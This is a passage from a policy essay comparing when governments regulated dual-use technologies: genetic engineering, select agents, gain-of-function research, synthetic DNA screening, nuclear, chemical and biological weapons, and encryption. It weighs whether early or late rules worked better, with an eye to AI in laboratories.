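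These results change if the possible harm is much larger. If a dangerous use would cause harm of 400 in each period, waiting leads to a loss of at least 40.5, while even an early rule that nobody can repeal leads to a loss of only 10. An early rule can therefore be worthwhile for a technology that could start a pandemic, even if danger is unlikely and the rule is clumsy. But supporters could justify almost any rule this way by asserting an enormous harm, so they should also have to explain how the harm could happen and why its probability is not negligible.

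The example favors waiting by assuming that the government learns the truth after one period, although a laboratory might not notice in a year that its accident rate had nearly doubled. It also assumes that the rule prevents all the harm, which favors regulating early. If the rule stopped only half, perhaps because some work moved to unregulated laboratories, regulating early would prevent an expected harm of 2 in the first period at a cost of 5.

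### Questions for the historical cases

The record of earlier dual-use technologies can show how often these assumptions hold. Comparing the cases fairly means asking the same questions of each:

1. **When did the rule come?** The dates that matter are when it became binding, when the technology came into wide use and when it first did serious harm. Voluntary guidelines may matter, but they do not count as early regulation.
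2. **What did people know at the time?** It is easy to call a danger obvious after it has happened. It also matters who supplied the evidence. Genus and Stirling recount how the findings of one leading expert in the 1930s produced a mistaken limit for safe exposure to lead.
3. **Could the government revise the rule, and did it?** A rule may be easy to change in law but hard to change in practice.
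4. **What happened to the harm?** Accidents and deliberate misuse need separate answers, because a rule may reduce one without affecting the other.
5. **What happened to research?** The evidence might include abandoned projects, delayed products, or new work that became possible because the public trusted the rules.
6. **Who evaded the rule?** Some people may have hidden their work, moved abroad or switched to a similar technology that the rule did not cover.

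Famous cases cannot show how often early or late regulation succeeds, because historians tend to write about technologies that caused a disaster or a major political dispute. They pay less attention to technologies that needed no rule, or that a dull but effective rule kept safe.

Governments also cannot observe what would have happened under a different policy. If a government regulates early and no disaster follows, the rule may have worked or the danger may never have existed. In the two-period example, nine out of ten early rules would prove unnecessary, even when acting early was the right decision. A good outcome after waiting is equally weak evidence that waiting was wise.

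Comparing early rules with late ones can also mislead, because governments may act sooner on the technologies that look most dangerous. Technologies regulated early might then cause more harm than those regulated late, even if the early rules reduced that harm. Better evidence comes from countries that regulated the same technology at different times, or from a sharp change in harm soon after a rule took effect. Even then, other differences between the countries, or other events at the time, could explain the result.

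## When rules came for genetic engineering, dangerous pathogens and synthetic DNA

The United States regulated genetic engineering within four years of the first experiments, before the technology had harmed anyone. But it did not make laboratories declare which dangerous pathogens they held until someone had killed five people with one. It stopped funding some experiments that make viruses more dangerous at a time when few laboratories were doing them, and has rewritten its rules for them several times since. Laboratories had been buying DNA made to order for two decades before the government put binding conditions on the purchases.

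The early rules did not always work better than the late ones. How well a rule worked depended a great deal on whether someone was responsible for revising it and whether research was producing evidence that could justify a change.

### Genetic engineering and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s scientists learned to splice recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different sources, into bacteria, which then copied it. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread disease, but nobody knew whether this could happen. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other biologists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment and asking NIH to write guidelines.

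In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed that most experiments could resume if the containment matched the estimated risk, and that the most hazardous ones should wait. They also recommended using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, so that safety would not depend entirely on good technique. NIH turned this advice into guidelines in June 1976. Scientists who broke them could lose NIH funding, and institutions had to set up the committees that became today's biosafety committees.

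The guidelines were strict because they rested on a guess about the risk, and evidence soon suggested that the guess was too high. In 1977 infectious-disease specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. NIH scientists then put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The guidelines required a maximum-containment laboratory for this experiment, so they slowed some of the research that later justified relaxing them. NIH began to relax them in January 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions.

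Scientists often cite Asilomar as a model of early regulation. The pause lasted seven months, and the strictest version of the guidelines lasted about two and a half years. In 1982 the FDA approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria, and a large industry followed. No known outbreak has come from this kind of research, but that is weak evidence that the guidelines prevented one, because later research suggests the danger was small. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret the pause.

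The rules also made some research harder. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to copy the human insulin gene travelled to a military laboratory at Porton Down in England for strict enough containment, and failed because of contamination. Genentech, a new Californian company, succeeded first by using genes that chemists had made from scratch, which were not subject to the strictest requirements.

The guidelines seem to have been a reasonable precaution against an unknown risk, and NIH arguably deserves most credit for relaxing them when the risk turned out to be small.

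### Who was missing from Asilomar

One objection is that scientists judged their own work. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that they had made public policy in private. The historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), argues that the organisers defined the problem as accidental hazards, which scientists could claim to solve, and left out biological weapons and the genetic modification of people. She also argues that commercial and political pressure helped drive the later relaxation of the rules, and that scientists generalised too far from evidence about one weakened bacterium.

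The scientists' judgement of accidents has held up well. Their choice to leave out weapons looks worse, because the Soviet Union was then setting up a secret weapons programme that used genetic engineering. No safety guideline would have stopped that programme, but discussing weapons at the meeting might have prompted governments to look for it.

NIH answered part of the objection when it revised the guidelines. It added people from outside biology, including specialists in law and ethics, to its national advisory committee, and required institutions' committees to include outside members. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already gone further in 1976, when its city council halted some experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents with no expertise in the field studied the risk. The panel let the work go ahead with a few extra precautions.

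The other objection is that the rules did not bind all of industry, since NIH could withhold grants but some companies had none. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978 to extend the rules to everyone, and none became law. Most companies said they would comply voluntarily, and there is little evidence that they were more careless than universities. In the best-known early breach, in 1977, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the rat insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the results.

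Cambridge's 1977 ordinance applied to private laboratories as well as universities, yet biotechnology companies still came to the city in large numbers. This shows that a binding rule need not drive an industry away. But the companies came mainly for the scientists at Harvard and MIT, so the example does not show that such rules are harmless everywhere.

### The plague order and the anthrax letters

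Each law on dangerous pathogens followed a scare. In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post from a commercial supplier, claiming to represent a laboratory that did not exist. The supplier's staff became suspicious and alerted the authorities. Because owning plague bacteria was legal, prosecutors could charge him only with fraud.

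Congress responded in 1996 with a law on transfers of dangerous pathogens. From April 1997, laboratories that sent or received listed pathogens had to register with the CDC and document each shipment. These requirements would have made Harris's order much harder, but a laboratory that already held anthrax bacteria and never shipped them did not have to tell anyone.

The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. Investigators had no complete list of the laboratories that held the strain. A law passed in June 2002 closed this gap by requiring every holder of a listed agent to register. It also required everyone with access to pass a background check.

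The 2002 law came late, a century after scientists began working with these pathogens and after someone had used one to kill. An earlier version might not have prevented the attack. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines and killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. But if the FBI was right, the sender had authorised access and would probably have passed the checks. Earlier registration might still have helped investigators find the source sooner.

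The government can revise the list without a new law, and must review it at least every two years. Following a 2010 presidential order, it put the most dangerous agents in a top tier with extra checks on staff, partly to guard against another insider. Nobody has repeated the anthrax attack, but such attacks were so rare before 2001 that a quarter of a century without one is little evidence that the rules work.

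### What the select agent rules cost research

Many microbiologists feared that the rules would drive people out of the field. Dias and colleagues tested this in a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by examining publications on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after 2002. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that is not a select agent.

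After 2002, more scientists published more papers on both pathogens, newcomers arrived faster, and more institutions worked together. But two results supported the critics. Authors came and went more quickly than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*, and each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in US research funding as it had before.

The government greatly increased spending on biodefence at the same time as it tightened the rules, so that last figure can't be taken as the cost of regulation. If funding rises tenfold and the number of papers triples, each paper costs 3.3 times as much, even if the rules cost nothing. That increase is within the range that Dias and colleagues found. The new money also paid for buildings and drug development, which produce few papers, and the papers that result can take years to appear.

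The study therefore shows that the rules did not stop research on these two pathogens while funding was plentiful. It cannot show how much of the extra cost came from the rules. Its count of papers also does not measure the quality of the research or show what happened to research on pathogens that attracted less funding.

### Bird flu and the first pause

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, reported that they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. NIH had funded both teams, and no federal policy had required a special review of the danger beforehand.

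The results already existed when a federal advisory board asked the journals to leave out details. In March 2012, however, the board supported publishing revised papers. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments for a year. The government issued its first policy on dual-use research in 2012 and another for institutions in 2014.

The White House went further in October 2014, halting new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The decision followed a summer of accidents in federal laboratories and the discovery of the old smallpox vials at NIH. It initially affected about 20 NIH projects, and NIH later exempted roughly half of them.

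During the 38-month pause, the government commissioned a long study of risks and benefits from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and asked the advisory board for recommendations. However, Gryphon found little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes. Pausing experiments does not produce accident data unless someone also starts collecting them, so one of the most important quantities was still uncertain after three years.

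### A framework that reviewed three projects

In December 2017 the health department replaced the pause with a review framework. A funding agency had to refer any project it reasonably expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential, and a departmental panel then advised whether to fund it. By 2023 the panel had reviewed only three projects.

That number may be small because few scientists wanted to do such work, especially after a three-year pause, in which case the rule had already had its effect. Or agencies may have interpreted the definition narrowly and sent too few projects to the panel. In 2023 GAO, the congressional auditor, found that the department had not set a clear standard for what agencies should "reasonably" expect, which gives some support to the second explanation. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right because the department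 published little about its decisions and nothing about most projects that agencies chose not to refer.

The Covid-19 pandemic made the dispute much more bitter. Some people suspect that the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan that had received NIH money, and US intelligence agencies still disagree about its origin. That uncertainty also makes it hard to say whether the rules came early or late. The 2014 pause was early, because few laboratories did these experiments then and none was known to have caused an outbreak, but every later rule was late if such an experiment started the pandemic.

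The White House issued a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect on 6 May 2025. It would replace the policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017, and the Congressional Research Service expected it to bring more research under review. One option the Service gave Congress was to wait and see how agencies carried out the policy.

On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order to replace it within 120 days and to halt dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The replacement, which bans federal funding for such work, came more than 14 months later, in July 2026. Institutions had spent a year preparing for the original policy and then had to prepare for its replacement.

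The government has revised these rules often, with little evidence of how well the previous version had worked. The 2025 revision followed a change of president. The rules have stopped or delayed many research projects, but no count of accidents shows whether any version reduced the danger.

### Synthetic DNA before there were rules

Laboratories can now send a DNA sequence to a company that makes the DNA and posts it to them, so they no longer need to extract all their DNA from living things. In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook, New York, made infectious poliovirus without starting from a live virus, which showed that made-to-order DNA was a security risk. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) explains that the result did not surprise specialists, because of earlier work. It still changed the policy debate, because locking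 up samples was no longer enough to control a virus.

Companies acted before the government did. After the anthrax letters, a supplier called Blue Heron tried out software that compared orders with the sequences of select agents, and people investigated any match. But many companies screened only some orders or none. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short piece of smallpox DNA and had it sent to a house in London. He had chosen the piece with scientists' advice so that it would pose as little hazard as possible.

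Later that year seven suppliers formed a consortium. According to Epstein and colleagues, they wanted to have good rules in place before anything went wrong and to avoid more laws like one Congress had passed in December 2004. That law made it a crime, punishable by at least 25 years in prison, to make smallpox virus without permission. It was clearly early regulation, because building the virus from synthetic DNA was still very difficult. But it defined smallpox so broadly that it arguably covered the harmless virus in the smallpox vaccine, and suppliers feared that an ordinary order could make them party to a serious crime. The government's own advisers recommended repealing the law two years later.

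The companies also disagreed about how carefully to screen orders. In 2009 one group planned to have human experts check the closest match for each order. Two large suppliers proposed an automatic comparison with a continually updated list of dangerous sequences, which would be faster and cheaper but would catch less. Critics objected, and the two suppliers dropped their plan within months. In November they joined three others in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which adopted a common protocol for screening both orders and customers. This was an achievement for self-regulation, since competition could easily have pushed standards down.

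### Why the guidance stayed voluntary

In December 2006 the federal advisory board recommended mandatory common screening standards and proposed that federally funded scientists buy only from companies that met them. A government working group chose voluntary guidance instead, reasoning that officials could update it as the science changed and would not need a new bureaucracy to enforce it. *Double-Edged DNA*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, made the same case, arguing that regulations take a long time to write and are hard to modify when technology moves quickly.

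The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published draft guidance on screening synthetic DNA orders in November 2009 and received 22 responses, according to its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010). The final version, published in October 2010, asked companies to check their customers and compare orders with lists of controlled pathogens and toxins. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes it as the world's first national guidance of its kind and says that advances in the technology later made it outdated.

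The department did not issue a revised version until 2023. The main argument for voluntary guidance had been that officials could change it quickly, yet this guidance stayed the same for 13 years while the technology advanced. NIH began to relax its genetic engineering guidelines after less than three years. Officials can revise voluntary guidance at any time, but they can also leave it unchanged if nothing requires them to revise it.

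Another weakness of voluntary screening is that a supplier may win business by skipping it, because screening costs money and delays orders, as Gammack points out in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Gammack's company makes synthetic DNA and would benefit if its rivals had to bear the same costs. Still, industries rarely ask for binding rules, and suppliers know better than anyone how much screening costs. According to the Congressional Research Service, some suppliers also signed a June 2026 open letter calling for mandatory screening. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that researchers and former White House officials signed it too.

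### Two years of uncertainty

In April 2024 the White House adopted the advisory board's 2006 idea. Its framework required scientists, as a condition of federal life-sciences funding, to buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it only from suppliers that screened. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes two stages. From April 2025 suppliers would have to screen sequences of 200 or more nucleotides, the individual letters of DNA. From October 2026 the threshold would fall to 50, and screening would also cover sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they did not come from a listed agent.

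It is unclear whether the framework was ever fully in force. It rested on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) says the revocation put the framework's standing in doubt. The May 2025 order then told the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. For a long time afterwards, the official web page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, said only that agencies would revise or replace it.

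Some in the field did not treat the framework as withdrawn, though it is often described that way. On 2 October 2026, Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, still expected the second stage to begin on 13 October and complained that the government had not published the guidance suppliers needed. During this period, suppliers had to invest in better screening without knowing what the next rule would require, or risk falling behind.

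### The national policy of November 2026

The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. Recipients of federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified companies, which the policy calls "Adherent Suppliers". The health department will publish the list of these suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

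The main change is that suppliers must put every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screening system that NIST has tested and verified, rather than just declare that they screen. They must also check who the customer is, report flagged orders to federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, verified screeners will also report flagged orders directly to bodies such as the FBI. NIST will decide which sequences count as dangerous and will test screeners and suppliers with simulated attempts to defeat them.

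The 50-nucleotide threshold brings many more orders under screening than the earlier threshold of 200. It also makes screening harder, because a short sequence from a dangerous organism is more likely to resemble a harmless one. Suppliers will probably have more false alarms to investigate. How well the policy works will depend partly on whether NIST's tests reward screeners for avoiding false alarms as well as for catching dangerous orders.

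Benchtop synthesizers make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. Under the policy, a new machine must not run any job unless a verified screener has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. In a self-driving laboratory, this would work much like an interlock, blocking a forbidden sequence even if an AI agent had requested it and a scientist had approved it.

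The penalties include up to five years without federal funding and resemble those in the July policy on pathogen research. NTI notes that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The requirements phase in over 340 days and will be fully in force on about 11 October 2027, almost 21 years after the advisory board first recommended making federal funding conditional on screening.

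### Praise and criticism

Biosecurity experts gave the policy "tempered praise" in *Science*, according to Homeland Security News Wire. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the *Science* article, describes their views. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomes the policy and thinks it will make misuse harder, but he finds some of its key terms vague and expects it to create a great deal of work for biosafety officers.

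Esvelt and NTI both criticise the policy for binding only federally funded buyers. It encourages suppliers to screen all orders but does not require it. A supplier with both public and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to combine two existing bills into one law covering every supplier that sells in the United States. This seems the right priority, because someone planning harm is unlikely to be buying with federal funds.

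Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries that the policy concentrates on synthetic DNA when scientists have many other ways to work with pathogens. She also notes that it applies to newly sold synthesizers and only encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins for machines already in use. She would spend more on vaccines and hospitals, which would help in a pandemic whatever its cause. That argument supports spending on screening as well, since screening is cheap compared with a national vaccine programme.

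Funding may be the most immediate problem. NIST has to write the standards, test the screeners and maintain the list of dangerous sequences within months, but the policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding". Endy is unsure whether the funding will come. If NIST verifies no screeners by the autumn of 2027, the government will have to delay the policy or leave scientists with nobody to buy from.

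Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call the policy "a big step". They work for Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds DNA screening. They explain more clearly than most supporters of a rule what would count as success and what would change their minds. By 2030, they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and DNA to stay cheap and easy to buy for legitimate users. They say they would give screening a lower priority if new technology made it much less effective.

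### Effects beyond the United States

Under the policy, some foreign suppliers will need certification to sell to American universities. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. They argue that US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because a foreign company that screens for American customers may screen for others too. Their estimate applies better to a law covering the whole US market than to a policy limited to federal grantees.

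They also warn that screening rules could entrench large suppliers, which can spread the cost of screening over more orders. Independent screening companies may help, because a small supplier can buy the service instead of building its own system.

Other governments have approached screening differently. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a law in December 2025 that would cover every supplier in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. New Zealand's bill has stalled because of a dispute over its other provisions, which concern genetically modified organisms. China has no national screening rule, but its largest suppliers have joined the international consortium. In a few years, researchers may be able to compare screening rates under voluntary, grant-based and market-wide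 rules, which would be better evidence than any single country's history.

### What the four cases share and where they conflict

| Technology | First binding rule | Early or late | How it changed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic engineering | NIH guidelines, 1976 | Early | Relaxed from 1979 as evidence arrived | Companies without NIH money |
| Select agents | Transfer rules in force from 1997 | Late | Extended to possession in 2002, tiered in 2012 | Agents not on the list |
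| Gain-of-function research | Funding pause, 2014 | Early, on the harm known at the time | Replaced in 2017, 2024 and 2026 | Most privately funded work |
| Synthetic DNA | Funding condition, 2024, replaced in 2026 | Late, because use was already wide | Review due at least every four years | Buyers without federal money |

In three of the four cases, the government relied mainly on its power as a funder. This let it act without Congress, which helps explain why NIH could move so quickly in 1976, but it left much of the private sector uncovered. Only the select agent rules apply to everyone who holds a listed pathogen, and Congress extended them that far only after an attack persuaded it to.

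The Congressional Research Service observes that the government wrote many of its biosafety and biosecurity policies in response to specific incidents. A fraudulent purchase led to a law on transfers, and experiments with flu led to a pause that covered flu and two coronaviruses. An incident makes it easier to agree on a rule, but the rule may fit that incident better than later ones.

The cases give conflicting evidence on whether early rules are easy to correct. NIH relaxed its genetic engineering guidelines within a few years, but the smallpox law of 2004 contained a serious drafting error that experts noticed quickly and could not remove themselves. Even when officials can amend a rule without Congress, they may not do so. Both the NIH guidelines and the 2010 screening guidance could be amended this way, but only the NIH guidelines had a standing committee to review them and an active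 programme of research into the risk.

They also differ in what frequent revision achieved. The genetic engineering guidelines changed as scientists learned more, and the field could plan for where the rules were heading. The gain-of-function rules changed almost as much with far less new evidence, which left scientists unsure what the government would fund. Collingridge wanted decisions that people could correct, but they can do that only if they know whether the last decision was a mistake.

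In all four cases, no one measured the harm well enough before and after the rule to show that it made people safer. Genetic engineering comes closest, but the evidence there mostly showed that the danger had been small. For the other three, the government still lacks basic figures such as the number of risky experiments, the rate of accidents and the share of DNA orders that suppliers screen.

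## When rules came for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and for encryption

Within a year of the first atomic bombs, governments tried to put nuclear technology under international control, but they failed. They banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925 but didn't agree to give them up and allow inspections until 1993. They banned biological weapons in 1972 without providing for inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had helped write the treaty, secretly broke it for about twenty years. The United States restricted exports of encryption, which scrambles data so that only the intended reader can understand it, long before most people used it. The government later lifted most of the restriction, but it was still weakening the security of websites 15 years after that.

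In the three weapons cases, whether anyone could check compliance mattered more than how early the rule came. That makes them awkward to compare with AI in laboratories, because an inspector can look for a pathogen in a sealed building, but the software that plans experiments with it is easy to copy and hard to find.

### The plan to own the world's uranium

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed a world authority that would own all uranium and thorium mines, control the plants that could make material for bombs, and license peaceful uses. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, the plan relied more on ownership than on inspection. If no country may run a plant that could make bomb material, an inspector who finds one does not have to work out what it is for. The authority would also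 stay at the forefront of nuclear research. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) explains that an agency that only enforced rules might not know enough to recognise a new threat.

Bernard Baruch, the US negotiator, changed the plan before presenting it to the United Nations in June 1946. He added sanctions that no country could veto, and the United States would start to destroy its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted disarmament first and controls afterwards. The talks had failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The arms race that followed produced well over 50,000 weapons.

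*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that the Baruch Plan would almost certainly have failed however well the diplomats had handled it. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb, and many US officials saw little reason to give up a monopoly they expected to keep for years. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have exposed Soviet military secrets, and rewording the plan could not have solved that problem. The paper draws on fewer sources for the Soviet side and covers only one case, but its argument is persuasive.

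The plan also rested on the mistaken belief that uranium was rare. By the 1950s geologists had found plenty of it, so an authority set up in 1946 would soon have had many more mines to control than planned. Collingridge expected early rules to be made in this kind of ignorance, although strictly these rules would have come late, since atomic bombs had already destroyed two cities.

### What nuclear inspectors missed

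In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share nuclear knowledge with countries that promised not to build weapons. His proposal led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, which inspects nuclear material but doesn't own the industry. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons, and the other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections.

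Sharing knowledge brought some countries closer to a bomb. India, which had not signed the treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a Canadian reactor and heavy water from the United States. The main response was to restrict exports. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), seven supplier countries agreed in 1975 on guidelines for what they would sell and on what conditions. France, a major exporter outside the treaty, joined only after the United States promised that the group would decide by consensus, which kept the guidelines weak. The group stopped meeting in 1978 because its members disagreed about what to do next.

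Inspection changed after 1991, when the world learned that Iraq had a secret weapons programme. Iraq had signed the treaty, and inspectors had been visiting for years. But the IAEA concentrated on the material and sites that governments declared, although it had legal authority to look further. Iraq did some of its secret work in buildings next to ones under inspection, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*.

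Two reforms followed. The suppliers' group resumed its meetings and in 1992 added controls on dual-use goods such as machine tools and lasers, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. In 1997, after a five-year effort described in *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*, the IAEA and its members agreed on an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Countries can choose whether to accept it, and 137 had done so by the end of 2024, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the basic safeguards agreement.

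### What nuclear inspection has achieved

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Inspection is only part of the reason, because bombs are also expensive and many countries rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. The clearest success of inspection is probably South Africa, which built a few bombs and then dismantled them. The IAEA checked the nuclear material South Africa declared and, at the government's request, assessed whether the weapons programme had ended.

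Inspectors can also report a problem without being able to stop it. In the early 1990s, IAEA inspectors' findings did not match North Korea's declarations. The agency reported this to the United Nations Security Council in 1993, but North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Iran shows how much inspection depends on consent. Inspectors visited Iranian nuclear facilities almost daily before Israel and the United States bombed some of them in June 2025. They have not seen the bombed sites since. In November 2026, The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported that the IAEA could not locate 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran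 to take 'steps' towards inspections* notes that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September. Inspectors still cannot enter the bombed sites.

Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. Whether or not the complaint is fair, a government that expects inspection to help its enemies will resist it, as Stalin did. The earlier inspections still have some value because the IAEA knows how much uranium is unaccounted for.

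### Chemical weapons: a late rule that negotiators had tested

In 1899, in the first attempt to ban chemical weapons, several governments agreed not to fire shells designed to spread poisonous gas. They used gas anyway during the First World War, killing about 90,000 people. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using chemical and biological weapons in war but not making or storing them, and it had no means of enforcement.

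Summerscales credits the protocol with helping to create a stigma that kept the major powers from using gas against each other in the Second World War. Fear of retaliation is at least as good an explanation, since the countries that did use gas mostly attacked people who could not retaliate with it. Italy gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s even though it had joined the protocol, and Japan used chemical weapons in China. Iraq, which had also joined, used them against Iran in the 1980s and in a 1988 attack that killed up to 5,000 people in the Kurdish town of Halabja.

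The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Its negotiators knew a great deal about what they were regulating. They had consulted the chemical industry, and many governments had run trial inspections at working plants to test whether inspectors could do their job without exposing trade secrets.

The convention's main strength is that it separates what it bans from what it inspects. It bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not the chemical is on a list. Inspectors need something more definite, so the convention also has three lists. The first covers chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. The second covers chemicals with some commercial uses, and the third covers those that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene, a First World War weapon now used to make plastics. Companies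 must declare what they make above certain amounts, and the most dangerous chemicals get the strictest inspections.

By July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The United States was the last to finish, 11 years after the extended deadline. No other treaty has eliminated a whole class of declared weapons under inspection on this scale.

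However, a member can keep weapons it has not declared. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that its forces had kept using chemical weapons, including chlorine, which is too widely used to be listed. Britain blames Russia for the 2018 nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, which Russia denies. That agent was not on the lists either, but the ban still covered it. Members added it and related chemicals in 2019, the first time they had changed the lists.

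The convention also lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, but none ever has, so the power is weaker in practice than on paper. Governments may fear a demand in return, or embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best case for a late and well-informed rule, but many people were killed by gas during the delay, and much of the experience that improved the convention came from those deaths. It is also unclear whether the same treaty would have been possible much earlier, since the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection only in the late 1980s.

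### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, making and storing biological weapons. It came after Japan had spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War, but just before scientists began to splice genes, so it was early for the technology that worries governments most today.

Unlike the chemical convention, the Biological Weapons Convention has no system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union opposed inspectors on its territory, and Western governments did not push for them, partly because they thought biological weapons had little military value. The United States had already given up its own programme in 1969. The treaty was easy to agree on because, without inspections, it did little to constrain anyone who meant to cheat.

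The Soviet Union responded by expanding its programme. Within two years of signing, it had set up a network of supposedly civilian institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Other countries suspected the truth but had no right to send inspectors, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992.

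Inspection might not have exposed it. A plant that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, and Iraq hid even nuclear work, which is bulkier, from inspectors next door. But inspectors with sweeping powers after the Gulf War did uncover Iraq's biological programme in the 1990s. They noticed that Iraq had imported tonnes more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons.

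From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated an inspection system. It would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. The talks collapsed, and members still rely on voluntary national reports, which many do not file.

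The American objection had some merit, since a determined cheat could easily have prepared for short visits to agreed sites. But the alternative turned out to be no inspection at all. Negotiators of the chemical convention had dealt with similar worries about trade secrets by trying out inspections and agreeing on rules for access.

### Encryption: the limit that stayed in the software

The United States long treated strong encryption as a weapon because it could prevent American intelligence agencies from reading foreign messages. This old military rule covered civilian encryption before there was much of it. In the early 1990s, a company could usually export encryption software only if its secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995, a computer scientist in France broke one in eight days by trying possible values on ordinary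 research computers. American customers could buy software with 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values.

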